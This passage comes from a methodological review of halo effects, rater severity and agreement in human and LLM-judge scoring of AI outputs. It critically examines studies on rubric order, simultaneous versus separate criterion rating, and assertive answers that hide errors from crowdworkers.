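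### Fit statistics and their blind spot

A residual is the gap between an actual score and the model's expected score. In the example above, a 4 from the first rater would have a residual of 1.3. Residuals can be large even when the model works reasonably well. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to eight people's scores for 1,600 machine-generated summaries, and the typical prediction error was about 0.9 points on a 5-point scale.

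Fit statistics test whether a rater's residuals are about as large as the model predicts. Infit, a common one, divides the sum of the rater's squared residuals by the sum of the variances the model predicts for those scores. A value of 1 means the scores scatter as much as predicted, a higher value means the rater is more erratic, and a lower value means the rater is more predictable.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used infit to select reliable raters of 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English. Eighty trained people had scored each essay for overall quality and on ten criteria. Only 12 of them had an infit between 0.5 and 1.5 on all eleven scales. These 12 agreed with each other much more than the full group did. On overall quality, for example, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was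 0.58 for the 12 and 0.30 for all 80.

But a rater with strong halo can still fit the model well, because the model described above gives each output a single quality. A rater who gives the paracetamol answer 1 for safety and 4 for fluency may be right, but no single quality fits both scores well, so the residuals will be large. A rater who gives it 4 for nearly everything is easier to predict. If many answers are this uneven, an evaluator who removes the raters with the highest infit could lose the careful ones and keep those with the strongest halo. Bannò and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate model to each criterion, but separate models can't detect halo either, because halo is a relation between criteria.

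### Residual halo depends on the calibration

Residual halo is the correlation between criterion scores that remains after a model has accounted for quality, severity and difficulty. Suppose a rater likes one answer and scores it higher than the model expects on correctness, clarity and tone, then scores the next answer lower than expected on all three. The residuals for the three criteria then rise and fall together. Averaging the correlations between these residuals gives one number for each rater, which should include less of the true correlation between criteria than the same average computed from raw scores.

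However, the expected scores depend on which other raters are in the table. Suppose for simplicity that the expected score is the average of all raters' scores, and that two people score an answer one point too high on every criterion because they like its opening. If they are the only raters, the average also rises by one point, so their residuals are zero and the halo is counted as quality. If 11 other raters score the same answer without this halo, the average rises by only 2/13, or about 0.15. The two people then have residuals of about 0.85 on every criterion, so the halo can be detected.

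The August 2026 audit *LLM Judges as Raters* shows this dependence in real data. It calculated residual halo for trained people who had scored two sets of English-language school essays on several traits. Their values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the calibration used only their own scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they were calibrated jointly with 11 language models. One possible reason, suggested by the example with the opening, is that any impression the human raters shared would have counted as quality in the first calibration but not in the second. The change was large enough to reverse the audit's original comparison of language models with people. Residual halo values from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same rubric and the same calibration.

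Even an average correlation of zero between residuals does not necessarily mean there is no halo. If only one rater scores each output, the model sets the output's quality to match that rater's total, so the residuals for that output sum to zero. With three criteria, this pushes the average correlation towards −0.5, however the rater chose the scores. To measure halo, evaluators need several raters per output who do not share the same false impression.

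Residual halo can also contain true correlation. Clear answers are often fluent even when their content is poor, so the residuals for clarity and fluency may correlate because a single measure of quality doesn't fully describe the outputs. Information from outside the scores might help separate true correlation from halo. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) uses rating times from onscreen assessments for this purpose.

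### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory is a way of dividing the variance in scores among its sources and then estimating how dependable the scores would be with more raters or criteria. If every rater scores every output on every criterion, there are seven sources. The percentages here are invented.

| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 40% | Some outputs score higher overall |
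| Raters | 15% | Some raters are more severe |
| Criteria | 5% | High scores are rarer on some criteria |
| Outputs × raters | 15% | A rater likes or dislikes a particular output on all criteria |
| Outputs × criteria | 10% | An output is better on some criteria than on others |
| Raters × criteria | 5% | A rater is stricter on particular criteria |
| Everything else | 10% | Random error and anything specific to one score |

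A halo effect specific to one rater adds to the outputs × raters variance, as does honest disagreement about how good an output is. If all raters share the halo effect, it adds to the variance for outputs instead, and we can't separate it from differences in quality.

Researchers summarise the results with two coefficients. The relative coefficient shows how dependably the scores rank the outputs, and the absolute coefficient shows how dependable the scores themselves are. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives both for a more complicated design with 31 sources of variance. In each case, the formula is:

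coefficient = output variance / (output variance + error variance)

The error in the relative coefficient includes only the variance that can change the ranking of outputs, which comes from outputs × raters, outputs × criteria and the residual. The error in the absolute coefficient also includes the variance from raters, criteria and raters × criteria. Each part is divided by the number of raters, criteria or both that the evaluator averages over.

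With one rater and four criteria, the relative error is 15 + 10/4 + 10/4 = 20, so the relative coefficient is 40/60, or 0.67. The absolute coefficient is 0.52. Tripling the number of scores by using three raters would raise the relative coefficient to 0.83. Tripling it by using one rater and twelve criteria would raise the coefficient only to 0.71, because the rater's general impression of an output affects all twelve scores. The calculation assumes that the criteria are interchangeable samples from a larger set, which is doubtful when one of them is safety.

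Estimates from other fields suggest that raters can account for a substantial share of the variance in scores. A review of examiners in practical clinical examinations, *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, mentions a report that severity accounted for as much as 45% of the variance. Such figures depend on the raters and on how much the outputs differ, so they don't carry over to AI outputs. They can also be imprecise when there are few raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) had only two human raters for its 30 writers, which is too few to show much about how raters in general vary.

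*Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how many raters AI evaluations need. The study applied the many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 human safety ratings of AI conversations and then simulated teams of raters. Diverse teams of eight to ten reached a reliability of at least 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. Because the teams differed in both size and diversity, the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

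### Agreement does not rule out a shared halo

If two raters both give the paracetamol answer 4 for safety because it opens well, they agree perfectly but are both wrong. Having them score separately doesn't help, because they read the same opening. Averaging over more raters reduces the errors that differ between people but leaves the ones they share.

Raters can agree with each other and still show halo. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review, describes an older study of staff ratings in ten nursing homes. Independent raters' scores agreed to a significant degree, but the ratings still had leniency and halo. The study did not involve AI.

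Agreement can also be high because nearly all the scores are the same. In the news-summary data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.50. Most raters gave 7 very often, so many of the matches would have occurred by chance. The summaries may have been that accurate, or the raters may not have been able to tell the scores apart.

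Raters may agree with each other while using a scale that doesn't work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models score social media comments on questions from a hate-speech survey. Agreement on the question about violence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. But in the many-facet Rasch model, the thresholds between the five responses were out of order, so a higher step could be easier to reach than a lower one. When this happens, some middle response is not the most likely choice at any level of quality. Human raters had similar trouble with the survey's question about genocide, and the dataset's creators reduced its five responses to two.

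### Rank correlations can reward overall impressions

Bannò and colleagues show that a high correlation with people's reference scores on a criterion is not safe evidence that a language-model judge can assess that criterion. Evaluators often test a judge by checking whether it ranks outputs in the same order as the reference scores, and they may rely on such correlations when they check each criterion separately.

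They calculated reference scores from their 12 selected raters and compared them with scores from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and from a single human rater picked at random for each essay. Then they checked how well a score for *overall quality* matched the reference for each criterion.

| Reference criterion | Person, scoring the criterion | Person, scoring overall quality | GPT-4.1, scoring the criterion | GPT-4.1, scoring overall quality |
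|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Logicality | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.91 |

In every row, the overall score matched the reference better than the criterion's own score did. GPT-4.1 judged willingness to communicate poorly when asked about it directly, but a developer who used its overall score instead would have found a correlation of 0.91 with the reference and might have thought the problem was solved.

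This is possible because the reference scores hardly differ in how they rank the essays. The reference for overall quality correlated at 0.99 with complexity and 0.98 with both logicality and willingness to communicate. Some of this correlation may be real, and averaging over 12 people removes random error that would otherwise hide it. But the raters were told to score overall quality before the ten criteria, so a halo could have affected all 12 in the same way. We can't tell from the reference scores how much of the similarity is real.

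Bannò and colleagues therefore propose putting the criteria on a common scale and measuring how far each of an essay's scores is above or below that essay's average. If an answer scores −1.2 for correctness, 0.9 for clarity and 0.6 for tone, its average is 0.1 and its correctness score is 1.3 below that. A judge that gives this answer 0.1 on every criterion would miss the weakness in correctness, even if it ranked the answers perfectly overall.

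Individual human raters did only moderately well on this test. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, where guessing would score about 12, they averaged 31 for finding an essay's relative weaknesses and 35 for finding its strengths. These figures may be too high, because the raters had helped to produce the reference scores and the researchers reported results at the best cut-off for each criterion. The test checks a judge's criterion scores better than rank correlation does, but any halo effect in the reference scores still affects its results.

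### Ratings without a stable judgement behind them

All of these methods assume that a rater has some judgement of the output and that the score expresses it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses people's ratings to build a reward model. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

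The evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, people scored replies from language models, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent in 56% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless raters with few pairs were much less consistent than those with many, so the median may be based largely on people with very few pairs.

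The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM where someone gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54. But the researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. The split between the two categories also depends largely on content, because the researchers count a preference as missing only when the item gives people little reason to have one.

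PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words, and 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

More consistent raters also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random noise would not do this. Some of the effect may be an artifact of how consistency was measured, however. Someone who rates almost every prompt above 90 can rarely produce a 15-point difference, so they will seem consistent even if they barely read the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

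The objection is weaker for criteria with a checkable answer, such as whether a dose is right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings probably reflect stable judgements, particularly where the difference in quality is clear.

For other criteria, the lack of a stable judgement could produce halo. A rater with no view on tone still has to enter a number, and may base it on their overall impression of the answer. Their scores would then correlate strongly across criteria within a session but could change if they rated the same answer again a month later. A many-facet Rasch model fitted to the first session would still estimate a severity for this rater, but the evaluator could not tell from that estimate whether the severity would stay the same in later sessions.

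Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small number of items so that evaluators can separate variation between occasions from other sources of variance. Repetition won't reveal consistent differences in how raters interpret a criterion, though. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the evaluator may have to interview them to find out.

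## Experiments on rating criteria together, apart and in different orders

Scores alone can't show how much of the similarity between criteria is real, but experimenters can get closer to an answer by changing the rating task while keeping the texts the same. True correlation depends on the texts, so if scores for coherence and readability become more alike when people give both in one sitting, something about the task must have caused the change, though not necessarily halo.

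### Five criteria, separately or at once

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, made this comparison with texts written by people. They paid workers on the crowdsourcing marketplace Lancers to write a review of a favourite restaurant or a profile of their own skills, as if applying to an advertising agency. They collected 50 reviews and 36 usable profiles. Crowdworkers then scored the texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality.

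In the separate condition, each task showed one text and one criterion and paid 2 cents. In the simultaneous condition, each task covered all five criteria, in shuffled order, and paid 5 cents. Ito and Kashima collected 100 separate scores for each text on each criterion. They also collected 74 simultaneous scores for the reviews and 100 for the profiles. In total, 549 people scored reviews and 589 scored profiles.

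| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, simultaneous | Profiles, separate | Profiles, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance across criteria | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance across texts | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |
| Spread of averages (standard deviation) | 0.850 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.957 |

Scoring all the criteria at once hardly changed the mean score, so it did not make people more lenient. The average variance across criteria within one worker's scores for a text fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. For comparison, changing the 5 to a 4 in the scores 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 lowers their variance from 0.56 to 0.24, which is a somewhat larger change than Ito and Kashima found for reviews.

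Both falls were statistically significant, but the tests treated every pairing of a worker with a text as an independent observation (over 9,000 for reviews), although one worker could contribute up to 50. The p-values therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is. The falls were about 0.39 standard deviations for reviews and 0.29 for profiles, which most psychologists would call small to moderate.

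### Is it halo?

Ito and Kashima conclude that simultaneous rating caused a halo effect, and they built a statistical correction for it. The other two rows of the table help to test that conclusion. The variance across texts shows how much a worker's scores on one criterion varied between texts. The spread of averages comes from averaging each worker's scores over the criteria for each text and measuring how much those averages varied.

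At least two other processes could have narrowed the profiles. One is central tendency, since workers gave more 3s and 4s in the simultaneous condition. The other is day-to-day inconsistency. Ito and Kashima released the separate tasks on different days, so a worker might have scored coherence in a generous mood and readability in a strict one, whereas in the simultaneous condition one mood applied to all five scores. Such changes in mood add variance across criteria that is unrelated to how well workers tell the criteria apart.

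Each process should leave a different pattern:

| | Variance across criteria | Variance across texts | Spread of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in simultaneous rating | Fell | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Halo | Falls | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays the same |
| Central tendency | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Day-to-day shifts | Falls | Stays the same | Rises |

Central tendency alone would have pushed workers' averages closer together, but they moved slightly apart. Day-to-day shifts explain that wider spread, because moods partly cancel out over five days but not within one sitting, but they don't explain why scores varied less across texts. Halo is the only one of the three that fits every column by itself. Central tendency and day-to-day shifts could together produce the same pattern, though, even if the shifts weren't large. If each worker's strictness varied between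 days with a standard deviation of about half a point, that would account for the whole fall in variance across criteria for reviews.

Shifts of that size are plausible, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people gave identical chatbot replies very different scores on different occasions. An experimenter could measure the shifts by asking some workers to score the same criterion on two different days. Any difference between the two scores would be inconsistency, which the experimenter could subtract before looking for halo. Alternatively, workers could do all five separate tasks on the same day.

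Pay could also have affected the result. Workers earned 2 cents per score in the separate condition and 1 cent per score in the simultaneous one. A worker in a hurry could read a text once, form a rough opinion and give similar scores on every criterion. That would be a halo effect caused by low effort rather than difficulty in keeping the criteria apart, and better pay might remove it. The form also asked for overall quality alongside the other four criteria, which may have encouraged workers to form a general impression and repeat it.

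Some workers took part in both conditions, including 137 of the 549 people who scored reviews and 262 of the 589 who scored profiles. How much this matters depends on which condition came first, and Ito and Kashima contradict themselves about the order. They write in one place that they published the simultaneous tasks after all the separate ones, and in another that they did the reverse. If the simultaneous tasks came first, workers may have remembered their earlier scores when they saw the same text again, and the real effect of separating the criteria could be larger than reported. If the simultaneous tasks came last, some workers had already read each text several times and may have scored it from a remembered impression, which would exaggerate the effect.

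Ito and Kashima acknowledge that even a worker who sees only one criterion, as in the separate condition, can base the score on a general impression of the text. Some halo may therefore be common to both conditions, and the experiment measures only how much more similar the scores become when workers rate the criteria simultaneously.

### Machine-generated text

In an earlier experiment, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018, *RankME*) took 100 outputs from each of three neural systems that turned a structured list of facts into a short text. Three crowdworkers rated each output on informativeness (whether the text included all the useful facts from the list), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and quality (an overall judgement that covered grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else important).

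Novikova and colleagues compared two setups. In one, workers saw the list of facts and the text and rated all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task. They tried both setups with a 6-point scale, magnitude estimation and their own method, RankME. In magnitude estimation, a rater scores each text against a reference text with a fixed score and, for example, gives double that score to a text that seems twice as good. RankME adds a relative ranking of all the texts to magnitude estimation.

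The table gives the correlations between criteria, first for rating together and then for rating apart.

| Scoring method | Naturalness and quality | Informativeness and quality | Naturalness and informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-point scale | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.15 → −0.18 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.03 → −0.07 |
| RankME | 0.28 → −0.04 | 0.55 → 0.74 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

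Rating criteria separately weakened one correlation and strengthened another. The correlation between naturalness and quality disappeared with all three methods (first column), and Novikova and colleagues conclude that collecting ratings separately can minimise the correlation between criteria. But the correlation between informativeness and quality increased (second column), rising from nothing to 0.54 on the 6-point scale. If separate tasks simply removed halo, no correlation should have gone up.

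A second change to the task probably explains the difference. When workers rated naturalness separately, Novikova and colleagues hid the list of facts, because nobody needs it to judge whether a sentence sounds natural. Workers who rated informativeness or quality could still see the list, which Novikova and colleagues suggest is why those two criteria stayed so closely related. If so, the correlations depended at least partly on whether workers could see the list, and the experiment can't show how much rating the criteria separately contributed. Finding out would have taken two more conditions, one where workers rated all the criteria together without the list and one where they rated naturalness alone with it.

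A correlation of zero between naturalness and quality is also suspiciously low. The workers' definition of quality included grammar and fluency, so even a rater with no halo effect should have scored natural sentences somewhat higher on quality. Perhaps the workers who rated quality with the list in front of them focused on checking facts and paid little attention to the prose. If so, separate rating removed some true correlation along with the halo. Random error could also explain the low correlation on the 6-point scale, where workers barely agreed with each other about naturalness, but it is a less convincing explanation for RankME, where they agreed moderately well.

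The agreement figures are the best evidence for separate rating in this experiment. Novikova and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when raters' scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. For quality, it was 0.02 on the 6-point scale when workers rated everything together and 0.41 when they rated quality alone. With RankME, it rose from 0.10 to 0.68. Agreement on naturalness also improved with every method, but agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on the 6-point scale.

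Agreement between workers was only 0.02, yet naturalness and quality correlated at 0.54 in the same condition. Workers had almost no shared view of which texts were good, but a worker who scored a text high on one criterion tended to score it high on the other. Workers' personal impressions of each text could produce this pattern, and so could differences in how harshly they scored. If different people did the separate tasks, differences in harshness could no longer link the two criteria, which would also have lowered the correlation.

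Novikova and colleagues also asked workers to tick one box if a text left out a fact and another if it added one. The ranking of the three systems depended on the type of error. TGen came first for missing information and Slug2Slug for added information. A single informativeness score would have hidden this difference, even if no rater had shown a halo effect.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a larger competition that adopted the separate design. Crowdworkers compared the outputs of 20 systems and a baseline, five at a time, rating quality with the input visible and naturalness with the input hidden, in separate tasks. This is a sensible way to collect ratings, but it makes the same two changes at once, separating the criteria and hiding the input, so it can't show which of them matters.

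These systems wrote short descriptions from a list of facts, and a worker could compare a text with its list in a few seconds. A good opening therefore had much less chance to influence the scores than in the modern chatbot's paracetamol answer, where a rater had to read several confident paragraphs before reaching a mistake.

### Which criterion comes first

When raters score everything at once, the criteria still have to appear in some order. Research on the effects of this order comes mainly from essay marking. In a 2015 eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim, nine raters looked longest at the categories on the left of the rubric and least at mechanics (spelling, punctuation and so on), on the far right. They also agreed least about mechanics. But the categories on the right had fewer words and were worth fewer points, so the raters had good reasons to spend less time on them.

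Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, designed an experiment to remove that problem. The raters were 31 undergraduates, all native English speakers who had never marked essays. They scored 20 placement-test essays by learners of English on content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, each worth 20 points. Half began with a rubric that listed the categories in that order, and half with one that listed them in reverse order. Five weeks later, each group trained on the other version and scored the same essays again. During training, Ballard gave each category equal attention, allowing for its length.

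Ballard concludes that a category's position affected how important raters thought it was, how much of it they remembered, how long they looked at it and how severely they scored it, mostly for the categories at the two ends. The evidence for the effects on perceived importance and memory is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

Students rated the importance of the rubric's descriptors from 1 to 10. If position mattered, the two groups should have ranked the categories differently, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). Its partial eta squared was 0.058, meaning it accounted for about 6% of the variance left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. The category itself had a much larger effect, at 0.369. Both groups thought that organization and content mattered most.

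After five weeks, raters who had trained with mechanics last rated mechanics 1.65 points below organization, while those who had trained with mechanics first rated it 0.84 points below. Only the first gap was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gaps differ.

The results for memory are somewhat stronger. Students filled in a blank rubric with as many descriptors as they could remember, and the two groups remembered different categories (p = 0.02, partial eta squared 0.122). Five weeks after training, students who had learned content first recalled 33% of it, against 15% for those who had learned it last. Content was the only category with a significant difference between groups. However, the group that learned content first also remembered more about mechanics, 55% against 38%, even though mechanics was last on their rubric. The two gaps are almost the same size, and position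 can explain only one of them. That group may have had better memories or paid more attention in training. Once both groups had trained on the second rubric, the difference in what they remembered was no longer significant.

In a summary written for a research foundation, Ballard also reports a halo effect, in which the first category influenced how severely raters scored the later ones. This finding matters most for scores, but the summary doesn't include the size of the effect. The memory results can't be used to estimate it, because raters may remember more about a category without letting it influence how they score the others.

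### Random order and halo

Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, measured halo directly. Eleven Korean raters, either master's students or teachers of English, scored 30 essays by Asian learners of English about smoking in restaurants. They were new to the rubric, but Kim had trained them. Kim excluded a twelfth rater for scoring too erratically. The rubric had 7-point scales for content, organization, vocabulary and language use. Raters saw one criterion at a time next to the essay and could not go back to change a score.

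Every rater scored the essays three times, at least a week apart. The criteria appeared in the standard order in one session, in reverse in another, and in random order in the third. Different groups of raters did the sessions in different sequences, so practice should not favour any one order.

Kim reports that random order reduced halo in the group as a whole. Whether it did depends on the measure.

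| Measure | Less halo means | Standard | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation index | Higher | 4.68 | 4.36 | 6.44 |
| Average correlation between criteria | Lower | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Average variance across criteria within an essay | Higher | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Raters who appeared to show halo | Lower | 4 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Kim's conclusion is based on the separation index from a many-facet Rasch model, which compares the differences in difficulty between criteria with the error in measuring them. The reasoning is that raters who can't tell the criteria apart will make them all look equally difficult.

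But the index can rise while halo stays the same. Suppose a rater gives one essay 5 on all four criteria and another essay 3 on all four. If the rater then takes a point off each essay's organization score, the essays get 5, 4, 5, 5 and 3, 2, 3, 3. The criteria now differ in difficulty, so the index goes up. The rater still hasn't noticed anything about either essay's particular strengths, and the criteria still correlate perfectly.

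Something like this may have happened in the random-order session. The average score for organization was 3.26, compared with 3.47 in standard order and 3.49 in reverse, while the averages for the other three criteria hardly changed. This drop of about 0.2 points on one 7-point scale accounts for much of the improvement in the index.

The best order differed across the other measures. Random order had the lowest average correlation, but only by 0.02. Standard order had the most variance within essays, and reversed order had the fewest raters who appeared to show halo. Two raters appeared to show halo in all three sessions, which suggests that the order made little difference, at least for them.

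Kim explains the result by noting that both fixed orders put similar criteria next to each other: content beside organization, and vocabulary beside language use. Scoring one criterion could bring related ideas to mind and influence the next score, much like the proximity error that Saal and colleagues mention. The correlations within these pairs fell slightly in random order, for example from 0.90 in standard order to 0.86 for content and organization. Random order is a weak test of the explanation, because with four criteria it still puts any given pair side by side half the time. A fixed order that always kept similar criteria apart would be a better test.

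The largest difference in Kim's data is between two groups of raters, not between orders. Before the main experiment, four experienced teachers of English scored the same essays on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Kim shuffled the essays each time so that the teachers would not remember their earlier scores. Correlations between criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 for the teachers, and from 0.60 to 0.90 for the 11 newer raters across all three orders. The teachers' average scores for the four criteria ranged from 2.83 for organization to 4.50 for language use, a difference of 1.67 points, while the newer raters' averages never differed by more than 0.41.

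Separate sessions may have helped the teachers distinguish the criteria, but the teachers also had more experience than the newer raters, and day-to-day inconsistency could have lowered the correlations between their scores, as it could have in Ito and Kashima's experiment. Kim used the teachers' scores to check the essays and did not set out to compare the two groups. Kim could have distinguished the effect of separate rating from that of experience if half of the newer raters had also scored one criterion per session.

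## Experiments on first impressions and later contrary information

Changing the scoring form can show whether one criterion influences another. But testing whether a rater who already likes an answer gives too little weight to a later mistake requires changing what raters read and when. Few researchers have done this with AI outputs. The closest experiments changed the tone of whole answers, the accuracy of the first few items in a session, or the quality of a medical student's performance partway through a consultation.

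### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. The design is still useful, but the error rates don't apply to current systems because the five language models they used, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, are long out of date.

The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told them to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions could also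 change how many errors the models made, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves.

The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error or an inconsistency (a misrepresentation of something in the request). It excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
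|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more errors in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect. Both groups marked factual errors in fewer of the complex answers than the simple ones, with the crowdworkers' rate falling from 5.1% to 4.4% and the researchers' from 25.0% to 18.6%.

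The researchers' figures are less precise than they look. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five versions, each percentage comes from about 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. But the crowdworkers' rates fell by two thirds from the cautious answers to the assertive ones, and it would take a large mistake in the researchers' checking to explain that drop.

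The experiment is good evidence of a halo effect from tone to factuality. It isn't evidence of primacy, because the assertive tone ran through the whole answer. It probably doesn't show discounting either, since crowdworkers can only discount errors they have noticed. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident answer may have made checking seem unnecessary. In that case, trust would have made them less attentive, which fits the weak version of halo, in which an impression fills a gap in knowledge.

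Another possible explanation is that errors in the cautious answers were easier to find, because those answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. Keeping the claims identical and changing only the wording around them would have settled this.

### Irrelevant answers and the priming test

An earlier part of the same study comes closer to testing the influence of an impression. Hosking and colleagues used 900 other outputs, including some that a model had written for a different request. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, so a correct recipe for sloe gin should count as correct even under a question about bicycle tyres. Crowdworkers still marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong, and as self-contradictory, more often than the same model's answers to the right request.

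Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decided the response was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Some crowdworkers may instead have read "factually incorrect" as "not the right answer to this question", although that explains why they marked factual errors better than why they marked contradictions. The irrelevance was obvious throughout the response, so the result suggests a halo effect but doesn't show that the early part of the answer mattered most.

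Factual errors also lowered the overall score only a little. In a regression of overall scores on the error marks, a refusal lowered the score by 0.95 points and a factual error by only about 0.35. If raters who judge overall quality care less about accuracy than about getting a proper response, a wrong dose in the paracetamol answer may lower its score only slightly wherever it appears, even if a good opening has no influence on the raters.

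The appendix reports a test of priming, in which one question influences the answer to the next. The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave an overall score afterwards, and Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those of people who had never seen the list of errors. In almost every case, the marked errors correlated more strongly with the scores of the people who had just marked them. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors primes people's overall judgement.

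However, the comparison changed two things at once, because in the primed group the same person marked the errors and gave the overall score. Someone who wrongly believes that an answer contains a mistake will mark it and also lower their own overall score. This raises the correlation between error marks and overall scores when both come from the same person, even without priming. The two groups' average scores differed by only 0.13 points at most for each of the four models and the human-written reference texts, and not always in the same direction. A cleaner test would compare one primed person's overall score with another person's error marks.

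### Later studies of missed errors

More recent studies confirm that people miss errors in text from language models and trust it anyway, but they don't isolate the effect of an early impression. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read a model's step-by-step reasoning in which researchers had planted errors. Participants missed the error and reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials with an omission, 14.5% of those with a contradiction, and 13.0% of those with an invented fact. Detection rates stayed about the same after the researchers excluded fast responses, so rushing can't be the whole explanation. Trust may lead people to overlook an error, but people who overlook an error also have less reason to distrust the text, so the direction of cause is unclear.

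When answers came without explanations or sources, participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) agreed with 78.2% of a model's incorrect answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. They also spent less time on the incorrect ones (0.89 minutes against 1.05). The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they don't expect the pattern to generalise. Participants probably found the wrong answers more plausible because they shared the misconception, which could explain the pattern without any effect from an impression formed by the answer's opening.

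People also often miss errors through simple oversight. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries that already had error labels, with a language model suggesting possible errors and people reviewing the suggestions. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their source, 128 contained an inconsistency. Any test of first impressions therefore needs to measure how many errors people miss without a first impression to influence them.

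### Carry-over from one output to the next

A rater's impression of one output can also affect the score of the next. In a contrast effect, a poor item makes the next one look better, and in assimilation, the next score moves towards the last one. UBC News' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012) describes a clear case of contrast. Physicians in England and Wales who train doctors graded videos of scripted consultations. One group first watched good performances and the other watched poor ones, then both graded the same borderline performances. The grades were 30 to 100% better after the poor performances, depending on the patient case.

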